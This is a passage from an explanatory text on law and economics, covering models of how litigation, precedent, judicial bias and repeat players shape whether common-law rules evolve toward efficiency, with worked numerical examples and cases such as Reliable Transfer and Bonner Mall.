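Suppose R is 0.8 in the coin-toss example. In the first round, courts replace one efficient rule and two inefficient ones, instead of five and ten, so the number of efficient rules rises from 100 to 101 instead of 105. It still approaches 133, but takes about 23 periods to get halfway there, compared with a little over four without precedent.

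The exception is fully binding precedent (R = 1), under which no rule ever changes and the law keeps its existing mix of efficient and inefficient rules. Miceli (2009), in *Legal Change*, sees this as the main advantage of binding precedent, because it can stop biased judges from making the law less efficient. But it would also stop better judges from correcting inefficient rules.

The cancellation depends on R being constant and the same for both rules. It would fail if precedent built up with each decision, because some rules would then become harder to replace than others. It also requires that precedent does not affect how often parties litigate, which is doubtful in Miceli's own model of accidents.

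### When parties litigate the efficient rule more often

Priest expected inefficient rules to cause more accidents and therefore more trials. In the 2008 paper, Miceli points out an opposing effect. A rule that favours plaintiffs reduces accidents by giving injurers a reason to be careful, but it also makes a trial more attractive to the victims of the remaining accidents.

The paper compares strict liability with a rule of no liability. After an accident, the defendant makes a single settlement offer without knowing how large the plaintiff's loss is. If losses are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the defendant's best offer equals his or her own trial costs. The plaintiff then goes to trial only if the award, multiplied by the chance of winning, is more than both sides' trial costs combined.

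Suppose losses are spread evenly up to $100,000 and a trial costs the two sides $10,000 in total. Half the judges favour plaintiffs and half favour defendants, but a judge who dislikes a precedent still follows it 60 per cent of the time. Plaintiffs therefore win 80 per cent of trials under strict liability and 20 per cent under no liability. Under strict liability, the seven in eight plaintiffs who lost more than $12,500 go to trial. Under no liability, only the half who lost more than $50,000 do.

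Now suppose that a precaution costing $200 would reduce the chance of an accident from 5 to 4 per cent, and that injurers take it only under strict liability. In 1,000 encounters, strict liability leads to 40 accidents and 35 trials, while no liability leads to 50 accidents and 25 trials. The total cost of precautions, losses and trials is $2.55 million under strict liability and $2.75 million under no liability, so strict liability is the efficient rule. But parties litigate it more often, so with judges evenly divided, its steady-state share is 25 ÷ 60, or about 42 per cent.

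Miceli is more optimistic about the general pattern because trial costs are part of the total that an efficient rule minimises. A rule that produces many trials is therefore less likely to be efficient, and litigation tends to remove inefficient rules. This is only a tendency, since in the example above strict liability's extra trials cost $100,000 but its other savings are larger. Priest's mechanism also becomes stronger if precautions make accidents less severe as well as less frequent, because careless injurers then cause larger losses, which are more worth taking to trial.

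In this example, precedent affects each rule's share as well as the speed of change. If judges ignored precedent, plaintiffs would win half their cases under either rule. Injurers would then have the same reason to be careful under both, so the litigation rates would be equal and each rule would have a share of one half. The strength of precedent still cancels out of the formula, but it changes the litigation rates used in it.

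### Judges, litigants and the rise of negligence

Miceli uses the two-rule model to interpret the shift from strict liability to negligence in nineteenth-century America. The historian Morton Horwitz argued that judges deliberately made this change to reduce what railways and other new industries paid for accidents. On this account, judicial bias was strong enough to establish negligence regardless of what the litigants did.

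The same motive cannot easily explain why negligence is still the main rule, since the railways stopped needing help long ago. Miceli attributes its survival to selective litigation. Strict liability compensates victims in full, so they have little reason to protect themselves. Under negligence, injurers take reasonable care to avoid liability, so victims bear the remaining losses and have a reason to be careful too. At a level crossing, for example, the railway installs a signal and the motorist looks both ways. If the negligence rule reduces accident costs, parties should litigate it less and it should last longer.

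The history fits the model but does not test it, because Miceli infers the lower litigation rate from negligence's supposed efficiency instead of counting cases under the two rules. The efficiency claim is also open to dispute. Under negligence, a railway that takes reasonable care on every journey does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may run too many trains, which strict liability would discourage. A simpler possible explanation is that judges kept applying negligence because it was the precedent.

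### Hadfield: efficiency-minded judges see a skewed sample

The models above assume that a judge who wants the efficient rule knows which rule it is. Gillian Hadfield's *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992) challenged this assumption. Judges learn about a rule's effects mainly from the disputes before them, and the existing rule influences who takes precautions, who has accidents and who sues. The people in court may therefore be quite unlike the people the rule affects.

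Suppose that 100 workshops each have a one-in-four chance of causing a $500 accident, so the expected loss is $125 per workshop. A guard that would prevent the accident costs $50 in 80 of the workshops and $200 in the other 20, which have older machines. Under the current rule, a workshop must pay for any accident that happens without a guard. The 80 workshops with newer machines install guards and stay out of court. The other 20 find it cheaper to pay for the accidents.

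Every case the court hears now comes from a workshop where a guard would cost $200. A judge who compares this with the expected loss of $125 will conclude that guards are wasteful. If the judge then abolishes liability for everyone, the other 80 workshops no longer have a reason to keep their guards. The total cost rises from $6,500 (80 guards at $50, plus 20 expected losses of $125) to $12,500.

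The judge in this example wanted to reduce costs and made no error about the workshops before the court. In Miceli's formula, p12 can be well above zero even if every judge favours efficiency. The mistake may also be hard to reverse, because injured people who expect to lose under the new rule will seldom sue.

A court could avoid the problem by excusing only workshops with old machines, or by asking how the rest of the trade operates. But the parties pay for most of the evidence a court hears, and neither has much reason to pay for evidence about people outside the dispute.

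### Judges with opposing biases

Other economists have asked whether biased judges might together produce good law if their biases differ. The idea goes back at least to 1921, when the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another".

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005), in *The Evolution of Precedent*, tested this idea in a model with two main assumptions. Judges have different personal biases, for example toward accident victims or insurance companies, and changing a precedent takes effort and may attract criticism, so only judges who strongly dislike a rule will change it. The answer depends on whether judges overrule precedents or distinguish them. A judge distinguishes a precedent by leaving it in place but holding that it does not cover the present case, because of a fact the earlier court did not consider.

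Overruling works badly. In a companion paper, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) found that it may make the law swing between extremes, especially if judges are polarised. Suppose a rule can be anywhere from 0 to 10, and 5 is efficient. A third of judges prefer 1, a third prefer 5 and a third prefer 9, and judges overrule a rule only if it is more than 5 points from their preference. If the rule starts at 1, the moderate judges leave it alone because it is only 4 points away. The first judge who prefers 9 will move it there, and later a judge who prefers 1 will move it back. The rule never reaches 5, even though the biases balance exactly and a third of the judges want the efficient rule. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that selective litigation did not solve this problem.

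Distinguishing is more promising, though it can also go wrong. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's example, courts must decide when a dog's owner is liable for a bite. The efficient rule always holds owners of pit bulls liable, because these dogs are so dangerous, but holds owners of golden retrievers liable only if the victim did not provoke the dog. The first judge dislikes dogs and holds all owners liable.

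Later, a golden retriever bites someone who kicked it. A judge who cares about efficiency would exempt the owners of provoked retrievers, which would complete the efficient rule. A judge who is fond of dogs would exempt the owners of all provoked dogs, including pit bulls, which might be worse than the original rule. If changing the law takes effort, the efficiency-minded judge may not bother with such a small improvement, while the dog lover still makes the larger and more harmful change.

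Even so, Gennaioli and Shleifer found that distinguishing improves the law on average when changing it is not too burdensome. Each new distinction brings a relevant fact into the law, such as whether the victim provoked the dog, and this gain in precision can outweigh the bias of the judge who introduced it. They called this result the "Cardozo theorem" in a version published in 2007. But they considered the conditions under which the law becomes fully efficient implausibly strict.

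Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez reached a more favourable conclusion in *Case Law versus Statute Law* (2008). In their model, precedent partly constrains each judge, so a ruling moves the law only part of the way toward that judge's preference. Over time, the rule becomes an average of many judges' views, with recent ones counting for more. They found that the law moves toward efficiency and becomes more predictable, and that judge-made law can outperform statutes when the efficient rule stays the same.

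Suppose that each ruling by a judge from the same three groups moves the rule one-fifth of the way toward that judge's preference. If the rule starts at 1, a judge who prefers 9 moves it only to 2.6, and a judge who prefers 5 will now move it too. In the long run the rule stays near 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If every judge could impose their own preference, the standard deviation would be about 3.3 points. Precedent therefore improves the law here, whereas in Miceli's two-rule formula it only slows change, because a judge must either keep a rule or replace it entirely.

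The averaging works only if the judges' preferences are centred on the efficient rule. If the three groups preferred 3, 7 and 11 on a longer scale, the rule would settle around 7, and hearing more cases would not move it closer to 5.

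## The view that precedent can entrench inefficient rules

In Miceli's two-rule formula, precedent slows good and bad changes equally, because upholding a rule does not strengthen it. Landes and Posner assumed instead that each decision makes similar later decisions more likely, so a court that applies a bad rule also strengthens it. This assumption changes Rubin's account of which disputes go to trial and reverses Priest's conclusion.

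### How each decision shifts the balance

Landes and Posner treat the law on any question as a balance between the precedents that favour plaintiffs and those that favour defendants. If the two sets have equal weight and the parties spend the same amount on a trial, each side has an even chance of winning. A new decision moves the balance slightly toward the winning side.

People respond to this balance of precedents before they reach a court. For example, when a government takes private land for a road, the precedents affect how likely the owner is to be compensated. If compensation is almost certain, owners invest in their land as usual. As it becomes less likely, they invest less or choose projects that pay off sooner. The resulting waste grows gradually as the precedents shift against compensation, and it is greatest when the government never has to pay.

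Landes and Posner objected to Rubin's assumption that one successful challenge replaces a rule and a failed one leaves it unchanged. They doubted that one efficient decision could cancel a hundred earlier opinions to the contrary. In their own model, successful and failed challenges shift the balance of precedent by similar amounts in opposite directions.

Landes and Posner's earlier article, *Legal Precedent* (1976), provides some evidence for gradual change. It treats past decisions as a stock of capital that loses value as new conditions arise. Landes and Posner estimated from citations in federal appeal court and Supreme Court opinions that precedents depreciate by about 4 to 5 per cent a year, so a precedent loses half its value in about 15 years. Citations are an imperfect measure, however, because a judge may cite a precedent without being influenced by it.

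### Why inefficient rules can lie dormant

Suppose both parties expect many similar disputes and agree about the odds. Let p be the chance that a trial ends in the efficient outcome. If it does, the new precedent reduces the parties' joint future costs by G. If it does not, their joint future costs rise by the same amount. With combined legal costs of C, their joint gain from a trial is:

pG − (1 − p)G − C = (2p − 1)G − C

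They go to trial only if (2p − 1)G is greater than C.

Take a joint gain of 200 from an efficient precedent and legal costs of 80, again in thousands of dollars. If the precedents already favour the efficient outcome and p is 0.8, the result is:

0.6 × 200 − 80 = 40

The parties go to trial. If the precedents favour the inefficient outcome and p is 0.3, the result is:

−0.4 × 200 − 80 = −160

Now a trial would probably make the law worse for the two of them together, and it would also cost them 80 in legal fees, so they avoid it.

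Suppose that in Rubin's example, a win for the insurer would save it 450 in future disputes and cost the bus company 250, and a loss would do the reverse. Trial costs are 40 for each side, and damages in the present case are ignored. With a 0.8 chance of winning, the insurer expects to gain 0.6 × 450 − 40 = 230 from a trial. The company expects to lose 0.6 × 250 + 40 = 190, which is less than the insurer would accept, so they cannot settle. With a 0.3 chance of winning, the insurer expects to lose 220 from a trial and has no reason to sue. The company would expect to gain 60 from a trial, but a defendant cannot start the lawsuit.

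Parties therefore litigate in areas where the law is already fairly efficient, and their lawsuits usually make it more so. They avoid litigating inefficient rules, so those rules stay in place, and drivers, landowners and insurers still plan around them. Average efficiency rises only because the good rules improve. This is the opposite of Rubin's process, in which parties keep challenging a bad rule until a court replaces it.

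If Landes and Posner are right, a lack of litigation could suggest a bad rule, whereas in Priest's model it suggests a good one. A lack of litigation could also mean that a rule is only moderately good. In the example, a trial is worthwhile only if p is above 0.7, so a rule with a 0.6 chance of an efficient outcome would also go unlitigated.

An efficient area of law can become dormant through bad luck. If each decision moves p by 0.05, two inefficient decisions in a row would reduce it from 0.8 to 0.7, where a trial no longer offers a joint gain. The chance of this in the next two trials is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. The parties would then have no reason to pay for the trials that might raise p again.

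Rubin's result is very sensitive to the cost of a failed challenge. In his version of the bus example, a 0.3 chance of saving 400 left the parties with a joint gain of 40 after legal costs. That gain would disappear if losing also raised their future costs by about 57, only one-seventh of what winning would save them.

Gradual change creates a further difficulty for both models. If the full difference between the inefficient and efficient rules is worth 400, and one decision moves p by only 0.05, a single precedent is worth about 20. No party would spend its share of 80 in legal costs for that, even if it were certain to win. For one precedent to be worth 200, the full difference would have to be about 4,000. Parties will therefore litigate to shift the balance only when the rule affects much future activity.

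### How Priest's result reverses

The litigants in Priest's model do not care about precedent, so they have no reason to avoid strengthening a bad rule. Landes and Posner accept that larger stakes bring inefficient rules to trial more often, but they argue that this makes the law worse. If precedents favour the inefficient outcome, most trials will end in that outcome, and each will add another precedent for it. Efficient rules are reinforced less because fewer disputes about them go to trial.

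In their illustration, each area of law has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly its precedents favour the efficient outcome. The scores are spread evenly at first, so the mean is 0.5 overall, 0.25 in the lower half and 0.75 in the upper half. After a period of litigation, the lower mean falls to 0.125 while the upper mean rises only to 0.80. The overall mean falls to 0.46, so the law has become less efficient on average.

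Landes and Posner chose these figures to illustrate the direction of change, but Priest's trial rates give a similar result. Suppose 100 areas start with a score of 0.75 and 100 start with a score of 0.25, and in each period parties litigate 10 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. An area's score is the chance that a decision in it will be efficient. Each efficient decision raises the score by 0.05, and each inefficient one lowers it by the same amount. After 20 periods, the mean score is about 0.80 in the first group and 0.14 in the second, and the overall mean has fallen from 0.50 to about 0.47.

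The decline depends on starting with equal numbers of efficient and inefficient areas. If 150 of the 200 areas were efficient at first, parties would litigate 15 efficient areas and 10 inefficient ones in the first period. The gains would then exceed the losses, and the average would rise. The starting mix has no long-run effect in Cooter and Kornhauser's model, but it can have a lasting effect when precedents accumulate. With the same judges and litigants, a legal system may improve if it starts with mostly good rules or get worse if it starts with mostly bad ones.

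Landes and Posner also expected areas with a score near 0.5 to move toward one extreme or the other. When precedents conflict, the parties are more likely to disagree about the odds and go to trial. Appeal judges want consistent rules because people are more likely to follow a rule they know courts will apply. Judges will therefore tend to overrule or reinterpret the weaker set of precedents, even if it is the efficient one. Landes and Posner acknowledged that this argument went beyond their formal model.

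One could object that their judges follow precedent mechanically. They replied that judges can have preferences of their own, provided that the judiciary's overall preferences change slowly. Past decisions would then reflect much the same preferences as present ones, and so would still predict them. This reply preserves the prediction but weakens the explanation, because courts might keep reaching inefficient decisions even if precedent had no influence on them. The remedy would then be to appoint different judges, and relaxing the doctrine of precedent would achieve little.

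### Disagreement can bring dormant rules back to court

Landes and Posner called it surprising that bad rules could go unlitigated forever, and thought this result was probably an artefact of assuming that both sides always agree about the odds of winning. They considered disagreement about the odds a very important cause of litigation in practice, and perhaps the main one. Such disagreement also becomes more likely as a rule ages, because an old precedent is a poor guide to what a court would decide today. A long period without litigation therefore makes a new lawsuit more likely.

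The example of the insurer and the bus company also illustrates this. Suppose the damages in the present case are 100, and the precedents are old enough that the insurer puts its chance of winning at 0.5, while the company still puts the insurer's chance at 0.3. The insurer expects no net gain or loss from the precedent, so a trial is worth 50 in damages minus 40 in costs, or 10. The company expects to pay 30 in damages and 40 in costs but to gain 100 from the precedent. It expects to come out 30 ahead, so it will not offer a settlement and the dispute goes to trial. Had both sides put the chance at 0.3, the insurer would have expected to lose 190 and would not have sued.

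The lawsuit gives the court an opportunity to change the rule, but it may entrench the rule instead. If the company's estimate is right, there is a 70 per cent chance that the court will uphold the old rule and replace a weakening precedent with a new one.

### Contracting around a bad rule

Parties to a contract can often write a clause to avoid an inefficient rule, as the film laboratory could. Landes and Posner found that this option also affects which disputes go to trial.

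Suppose the present rule is just good enough that the parties do not bother to write a clause. If a court makes the rule worse, they will write one, so their joint costs will hardly change. If the court improves the rule, they will save G. The second term in the earlier formula disappears, and they go to trial if:

pG > C

This has the same form as Rubin's condition. A failed challenge now costs the parties only their legal fees, because they can contract around its effect on the law. If G is 200, costs are 80 and p is 0.6, the parties expect a joint gain of 0.6 × 200 − 80 = 40. Without the option to contract, they would expect a joint loss of 40 and would settle.

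If p is 0.45, the parties still jointly gain 10 by going to trial, so they do, although the court will probably make the rule worse. The damage is small for people who can contract around the rule. The same precedent could do more harm if courts later applied it to strangers, who have no contract in which to change it.

These results hold only near the point where a clause becomes worthwhile. If the rule is much worse than that, everyone already contracts around it, and one favourable decision would not make them stop. If the rule is much better, nobody would write a clause after a single unfavourable decision, so the original formula applies.

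Merchants have sometimes avoided the public courts as well as their rules. In the Middle Ages, European merchants settled disputes in their own courts, and English common-law courts later absorbed much of the law the merchant courts had developed. Landes and Posner suggest that English judges may have wanted the business because litigants' fees made up part of their pay. Judges could not attract merchants by favouring plaintiffs, because merchants would have stopped trading with anyone who used a biased court. Landes and Posner therefore expected contract and commercial law to be more efficient than accident or criminal law, where the parties seldom choose a court in advance.

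Contracting around a rule works only if courts enforce the contract. Rubin cites work by the legal scholar Richard Epstein on contract terms that American courts had refused to enforce as "unconscionable", meaning grossly unfair. These included limits on a seller's liability for losses caused by a defect. Epstein argued that consumers could have good reasons to accept such terms, perhaps in return for a lower price. Others may think courts are right to protect consumers who did not understand what they signed. Either way, when a court refuses to enforce the clause, the original rule applies to the parties again.

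### Ship collisions and railway crossings

Landes and Posner predicted that the law on ship collisions would tend to be more efficient than the law on railway crossing accidents. When two ships collide, both owners may expect further collisions, and neither knows who will be the plaintiff next time. After a crossing accident, usually only the railway expects to be back in court.

Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly. In 1982, Rubin made a looser comparison using areas of law in which both parties had similar future stakes, such as car accidents, where an insurer is as likely to represent the plaintiff as the defendant. Elisabeth Landes had found that accident rates rose significantly after the adoption of no-fault insurance, under which insurers pay their own customers regardless of who caused the accident. Rubin accepted that this showed only that the older liability rules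 were probably better than one alternative, not that they were efficient.

Another was false advertising, where both the plaintiff and the defendant are businesses. Ellen Jordan and Rubin had examined every case with a claim under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that gave firms wider grounds to sue competitors. They concluded that the statute had made almost no difference, which could mean that the common law was already efficient or that the statute was badly designed. Rubin's examples support the theory only weakly, because he had no common measure of efficiency and did not select the areas systematically.

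The history of collision law shows that an unpopular rule can last a long time even when both sides have similar stakes. In 1855, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a rule that split the damage equally whenever both ships were at fault, however unequal their fault. Most other maritime nations later divided the damage in proportion to fault, as an international convention of 1910 required. American courts kept the equal split until the Supreme Court replaced it in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975).

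In that case, a tanker ran aground outside New York Harbor. The trial judge found the tanker 75 per cent at fault and the Coast Guard, which had failed to maintain a warning light, 25 per cent at fault. Under the old rule, each had to bear half the loss. On a loss of $100,000, this would have shifted $25,000 from the more careless party to the less careless one. The Supreme Court adopted proportional fault, partly because that rule would most strongly deter the conduct most likely to cause harm.

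Lower-court judges had criticised the equal split for years but believed they had to follow it. Learned Hand, a prominent appeal judge, wrote that they had "no power to divest ourselves of this vestigial relic". The Supreme Court had agreed to reconsider the rule in an earlier case, but it found one of the ships blameless, so the question did not arise. Defenders of the rule argued that it encouraged settlements because the parties could easily agree on an equal split. The Court was not persuaded, but if the defenders were right, the rule may have lasted longer because it kept disputes out of court.

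The rule lasted 120 years, which fits Landes and Posner's view that precedent can entrench a rule, but its sudden end fits Rubin's assumption that a single decision can replace one. The level of the court may explain the difference, since a supreme court can abandon a long line of precedents that lower courts must follow.

It is also unclear how inefficient the old rule was. Carstensen's (1988) *Explaining Tort Law* reviewed a later book in which Landes and Posner offered an algebraic proof that dividing liability by degree of fault does not make accident law more efficient. If this also holds at sea, the equal split may have been unfair but not especially wasteful. Carstensen objected more broadly that Landes and Posner's theory could not predict when efficiency would shape a legal doctrine. The contrast between ships and crossings is such a prediction, so testing it would be valuable.

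Fleck and Hanssen (2014), in *Courts, Legislatures, and Property Rule Changes*, provide some related evidence from railway land disputes. They studied a rule that reduced what nineteenth-century railway companies paid for land they took. In their example, a railway takes 10 of a farmer's 100 acres, which are worth $100 each. The new line raises the value of the other 90 acres by $5 each, so the company deducts $450 from the $1,000 it owes and pays $550.

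Every state allowed this deduction at the start of the railway boom, and every state where landowners challenged it in court eventually restricted it. Where courts upheld the rule, legislatures restricted it, sometimes decades later. This fits Rubin's suggestion that parties turn to the legislature when a rule is too entrenched to challenge in court. Fleck and Hanssen argue that the rule was useful while the railways were still being built and became harmful later, so the delays do not show that it was inefficient throughout. The landowners were also politically influential, unlike many people who lose under a bad rule.

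### Which of the 1970s results survive

Part of Rubin's result survives. Landes and Posner agree that lawsuits tend to make the law more efficient on average if both sides have large and similar future stakes. Rubin's stronger claim, that litigants will keep challenging an inefficient rule until it disappears, holds only if a failed challenge does very little harm. This is most plausible where the parties can contract around the rule, or where a high court is willing to overrule a line of precedents in one decision.

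Goodman's spending effect also still applies, and it can lead to litigation over some rules that would otherwise go unchallenged. When future stakes are similar, the side that would gain from the efficient outcome still has slightly more to win, so it spends more. Landes and Posner note that this can raise p from just below one half to just above it. If the precedent is valuable enough to justify the legal costs, the parties will then go to trial and the rule will probably improve. The effect is too small to help if existing precedents heavily favor the inefficient outcome.

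Priest's result is the most vulnerable to this objection. Inefficient rules may well produce more trials, but more trials improve the law only if judges are sufficiently willing to depart from precedent. Miceli found a more favourable result for unbiased judges, but in a model where precedents do not accumulate.

A simple combination of the two approaches shows how much the result depends on how often judges follow precedent. Suppose an area of law has a score of 0.25. Judges reach the efficient outcome 25 per cent of the time when they follow the balance of precedent, compared with 70 per cent when they ignore it. The area will tend to improve only if judges follow precedent in fewer than about 44 per cent of cases. Above that rate, further litigation will tend to entrench the inefficient rule, even though most judges would reject it if they were free to choose.

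## The view that law follows the parties with the most at stake and the most money

In Landes and Posner's account of entrenchment, both sides expect to return to court, so they avoid trials that would probably make the law worse for them jointly. But often only one side expects to return, and that party can largely decide which disputes a judge will hear by settling with some opponents and going to trial against others. The law should then come to favour whoever has the most at stake and can best afford to act, whether or not the resulting rules are efficient. Rubin's 1977 model allowed for this when a repeat player faced a one-shot party, but other writers came to see it as typical of litigation.

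### Galanter's repeat players

The term "repeat player" comes from Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), an essay on whether lawsuits can redistribute wealth and power. It appeared three years before Rubin's and Priest's papers and was not about efficiency.

Galanter's ideal repeat player expects many similar lawsuits, has little at stake in any one of them and can afford to pursue its long-term interests. An insurance company fits this description. A homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting may be in court just as often, but lacks the money to plan ahead.

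A repeat player has advantages before a dispute starts. It writes the standard contract, keeps records, employs specialists and gets to know the court clerks. Galanter divides the outcome of a case into the money that changes hands and the effect on the law. A one-shot party cares only about the money, but a repeat player can also "play for rules", giving up money in one case to get a more favorable rule for later ones. It settles cases that seem likely to produce unfavorable rules and tries or appeals those that seem likely to produce favorable ones. Galanter therefore expected precedent to be skewed toward repeat players.

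Stewart Macaulay's study of American carmakers and their dealers, which Galanter quotes, shows how this works. A federal statute let dealers sue a carmaker that had not dealt with them in good faith, and the courts had to decide what good faith meant. A carmaker could afford to spend $40,000 in lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer. It could fight the cases where the facts looked bad for the dealer and settle the others. Dealers accepted the settlements because they mostly wanted money.

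The US government was similarly selective. Its chief advocate, the Solicitor General, took only about a tenth of the government's appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government may have been choosing cases likely to set favorable precedents, but it also had a reason to avoid annoying the Court with weak appeals.

Galanter presented the argument as conjecture and noted several limits. Few lawsuits involve disagreement about what the rule should be. Large organisations act through employees who have their own interests. An insurance adjuster may let a large claim go to trial, even though settling would cost the company less, because approving a large payment could damage the adjuster's career.

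### A firm with 1,000 at stake and a victim with nothing

Suppose no court has decided whether a firm must pay for a certain kind of accident. A rule that made it pay would cost the firm $1 million in the future. The firm thinks either rule is equally likely, so it already expects a future cost of $500,000. A ruling for the victim would raise this to $1 million, and a ruling for the firm would reduce it to zero. The victim claims $100,000 and has no stake in the rule beyond this case. A trial would cost each side $20,000.

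Let p be the victim's chance of winning, which depends on the facts of the accident. The least the victim will accept is 100p − 20. The most the firm will pay is:

100p + 20 + 1,000(p − 0.5)

The last term is the expected change in the firm's future costs. If the facts favour the victim and p is 0.7, the victim will accept 50 and the firm will pay up to 290, so they settle. If the facts favour the firm and p is 0.3, the victim wants at least 10, but the firm expects to gain 150 at trial and will offer nothing, so the case goes to court.

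If the victim has strong facts in half of all accidents and weak facts in the other half, a court that heard every case would be equally likely to rule for the victim or the firm in its first case. But the court hears only the cases where the victim's facts are weak, so the firm has a 70 per cent chance of winning the first precedent. The firm has this advantage even if the judge is unbiased and its lawyers are no better than the victim's.

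If future victims would lose 1,800 from accidents that the firm could prevent for 1,000, the firm is the cheaper cost avoider and should be liable. If the victims could avoid the same accidents for 300, the firm should not be liable. The calculation above is the same in both cases because nobody in the courtroom has a reason to count the 1,800 or the 300.

Parameswaran and Samuel (2025) reverse the roles in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants*. Their model assumes that clearer law usually benefits defendants, so plaintiffs have a reason to settle or drop claims even if litigation costs nothing. A regulator that expects to bring many cases may avoid court to keep the law vague, which can make the regulator look captured by industry. Defendants with long-term interests may respond by creating test cases to force a ruling.

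### Paying to end an appeal or erase a judgment

Because most precedents come from appeal courts, a firm that goes to trial can still settle afterwards, before an appeal court sets a precedent. Suppose the victim with weak facts loses at trial and appeals to judges who often side with victims. The victim has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the appeal would cost each side 10, so the victim expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from continuing. The firm expects to lose 70 in damages, 10 in legal costs and 200 in higher future costs, so it will pay up to 280 to end the appeal. The victim could therefore settle for more than the 100 originally claimed, despite having lost at trial.

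Once an appeal court has ruled for the victim, paying the victim no longer removes the precedent. The firm would need a court to vacate the judgment, or cancel its legal effect. In the example, the firm would pay up to 500 for this on top of the damages, and the victim would have no financial reason to refuse.

The US Supreme Court restricted this practice in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). A lender had lost a federal appeal over the bankruptcy of a shopping mall's owner. The Court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled before it ruled, and the lender asked it to vacate the decision against the lender. The justices unanimously refused. They reasoned that a losing party that settles has chosen to give up its appeal, and that precedents are valuable to the public as well as to the litigants.

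The decision left room for exceptional circumstances, and it did not stop a repeat player from preventing a bad precedent by paying to settle before an appeal court rules.

### When settlements raise later claims

Galanter's argument assumes that a settlement has no effect on later cases. Galanter acknowledged an exception in car-accident claims, where lawyers share information about what insurers have paid. Depoorter developed this point in a 2010 article, which Depoorter and Rubin summarise. Lawyers and journalists spread news of unusually large or novel settlements more widely than news of ordinary ones. Lawyers then use the publicised settlements as benchmarks, and their clients refuse to accept less. Judges and juries may also find a new kind of claim less outrageous if another defendant has already paid one. These effects gradually expand liability.

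Settling to avoid a precedent could become expensive for the firm if later claimants learn what it paid. If the firm had no future stake, it might settle a strong claim for about 70, halfway between the least the victim would accept and the most the firm would pay. To avoid a precedent, it might pay 170. If ten later claimants then each held out for 170 instead of 70, the firm would pay an extra 1,000, as much as the unfavourable rule would have cost it. The firm therefore has good reason to insist on confidentiality.

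A large enough number of claims can have a similar effect. Galanter quotes a lawyer who represented welfare recipients in the 1960s, who said the welfare department could prevent a rule change by buying off a single client. But if the lawyers brought a thousand cases, the department had to buy off all of them, and its practice changed even though the written law did not.

Depoorter argued in a later article that plaintiffs with long-term interests may pursue a case even when they expect to lose, because public sympathy for the loser can pressure the legislature. For example, a firm that wins a precedent against a badly injured child may soon face a statute that overturns it.

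None of these effects depends on which party can prevent the harm more cheaply. Higher settlements would give the firm more reason to take care, which would improve efficiency if the firm were the cheaper cost avoider and reduce it otherwise.

### The cost of organising

The firm in the example has an advantage over future victims because it is one organisation and they are many strangers. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1982 that legal change depends on how easily each side can mobilise its supporters. Rubin made much the same point that year.

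Suppose pollution from a factory costs each of 1,000 households $1,800, or $1.8 million in all, and the factory could prevent it for $1 million. If finding and signing up each household costs $2,000, nobody will organise them. If that cost falls to $500, the households would gain $1.3 million from a favourable rule after paying to organise, which is more than the factory would lose. The law may now change, although the pollution and the cost of preventing it have not. Even then, many households would leave the expense to their neighbours, because they would benefit from a favourable ruling whether or not they contributed.

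Easier organisation can also help the side with less at stake. Suppose the pollution comes from 1,000 scattered workshops that would each have to spend $3,000 under a ban, while the households already have a residents' association. The households would gain $1.8 million from the ban and the workshops would lose $3 million, but only the households are organised enough to fight.

Rubin used this idea to explain the history of nuisance law, which covers harms such as smoke and noise. In the early nineteenth century, most disputes were between landowners with similar interests, and victims could easily get a court order against a nuisance. By the end of the century, the typical polluter was an industrial firm with much more at stake than any one neighbour, and precedents had come to favour polluters. Rubin drew on a study by Joel Brenner, who thought people might have accepted the pollution in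 return for the benefits of industry. The history therefore fits the claim that law favours the parties with the most at stake, but it does not show that those rules were inefficient.

Rubin was also responding to the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued that spending on lawsuits is just like spending on lobbying, so if lobbying does not produce efficient statutes, there is no reason to expect litigation to produce efficient precedents. In *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* (2007), the legal scholar Todd Zywicki describes Tullock's wider view that litigants are rent-seekers, who spend real resources to get wealth transferred to themselves instead of creating more of it.

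Rubin accepted the comparison and concluded that the important contrast was between two periods rather than between statutes and precedents. In the nineteenth century, organising was expensive, so individuals shaped both kinds of law, and both were often efficient. For example, statutes gave settlers title to government land and allowed married women to buy and sell property. Cities, literacy, telephones and television later made organising cheaper, and interest groups gained influence over both legislatures and courts.

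The evidence that this view holds for courts is weak. Rubin pointed out that outsiders had filed friend-of-the-court briefs in four of six cases in which judges had refused to enforce contract terms they found unconscionable. Six cases is a very small sample, and the briefs do not show that the outsiders influenced the decisions.

### Bringing absent parties into court

Landes and Posner thought friend-of-the-court briefs and test cases could partly make up for litigants' disregard of other people's stakes. Galanter hoped for similar help from trade unions, tenants' associations and civil rights groups, which can turn many one-shot parties into a single repeat player. These organizations can choose their cases, wait for good facts and refuse settlements that would leave a bad rule in place.

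A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people's claims, can also put so much at stake that the defendant can no longer treat the case as one gamble among many. Galanter quotes an opponent of such suits who imagined a firm with $1 billion in assets facing a possible liability of $2 billion. A firm that could lose everything is likely to settle, however, so the victims may receive money without obtaining a ruling.

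Posner favoured wider use of class actions because they make it worthwhile to pursue small losses, such as those from a fraudulent advertisement. Rubin replied that if judges preferred efficient rules, they would have allowed these suits long ago. Rubin thought they had not because no litigant had enough at stake to keep fighting for the right to bring class actions.

Rubin agreed that class actions could help with pollution and small frauds but doubted that they would improve the law generally, because groups that lobby for inefficient statutes could bring them too. Low-paid workers with union support, for instance, might have persuaded a court that wages below a certain level were unconscionable. They would then have obtained a minimum wage, which Rubin regarded as inefficient, without a statute. Opponents would also organise. The National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, for example,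 exists to fight unions in court over compulsory membership.

Rubin thought the outcome would be efficient if everyone could organise without cost and knew their own interests. When only some groups can organise, adding another may make the law better or worse, depending on which groups remain unorganised. In the accident example, a victims' association would bring in the absent 1,800. If the firm were the unrepresented party instead, the same association could help establish an inefficient rule.

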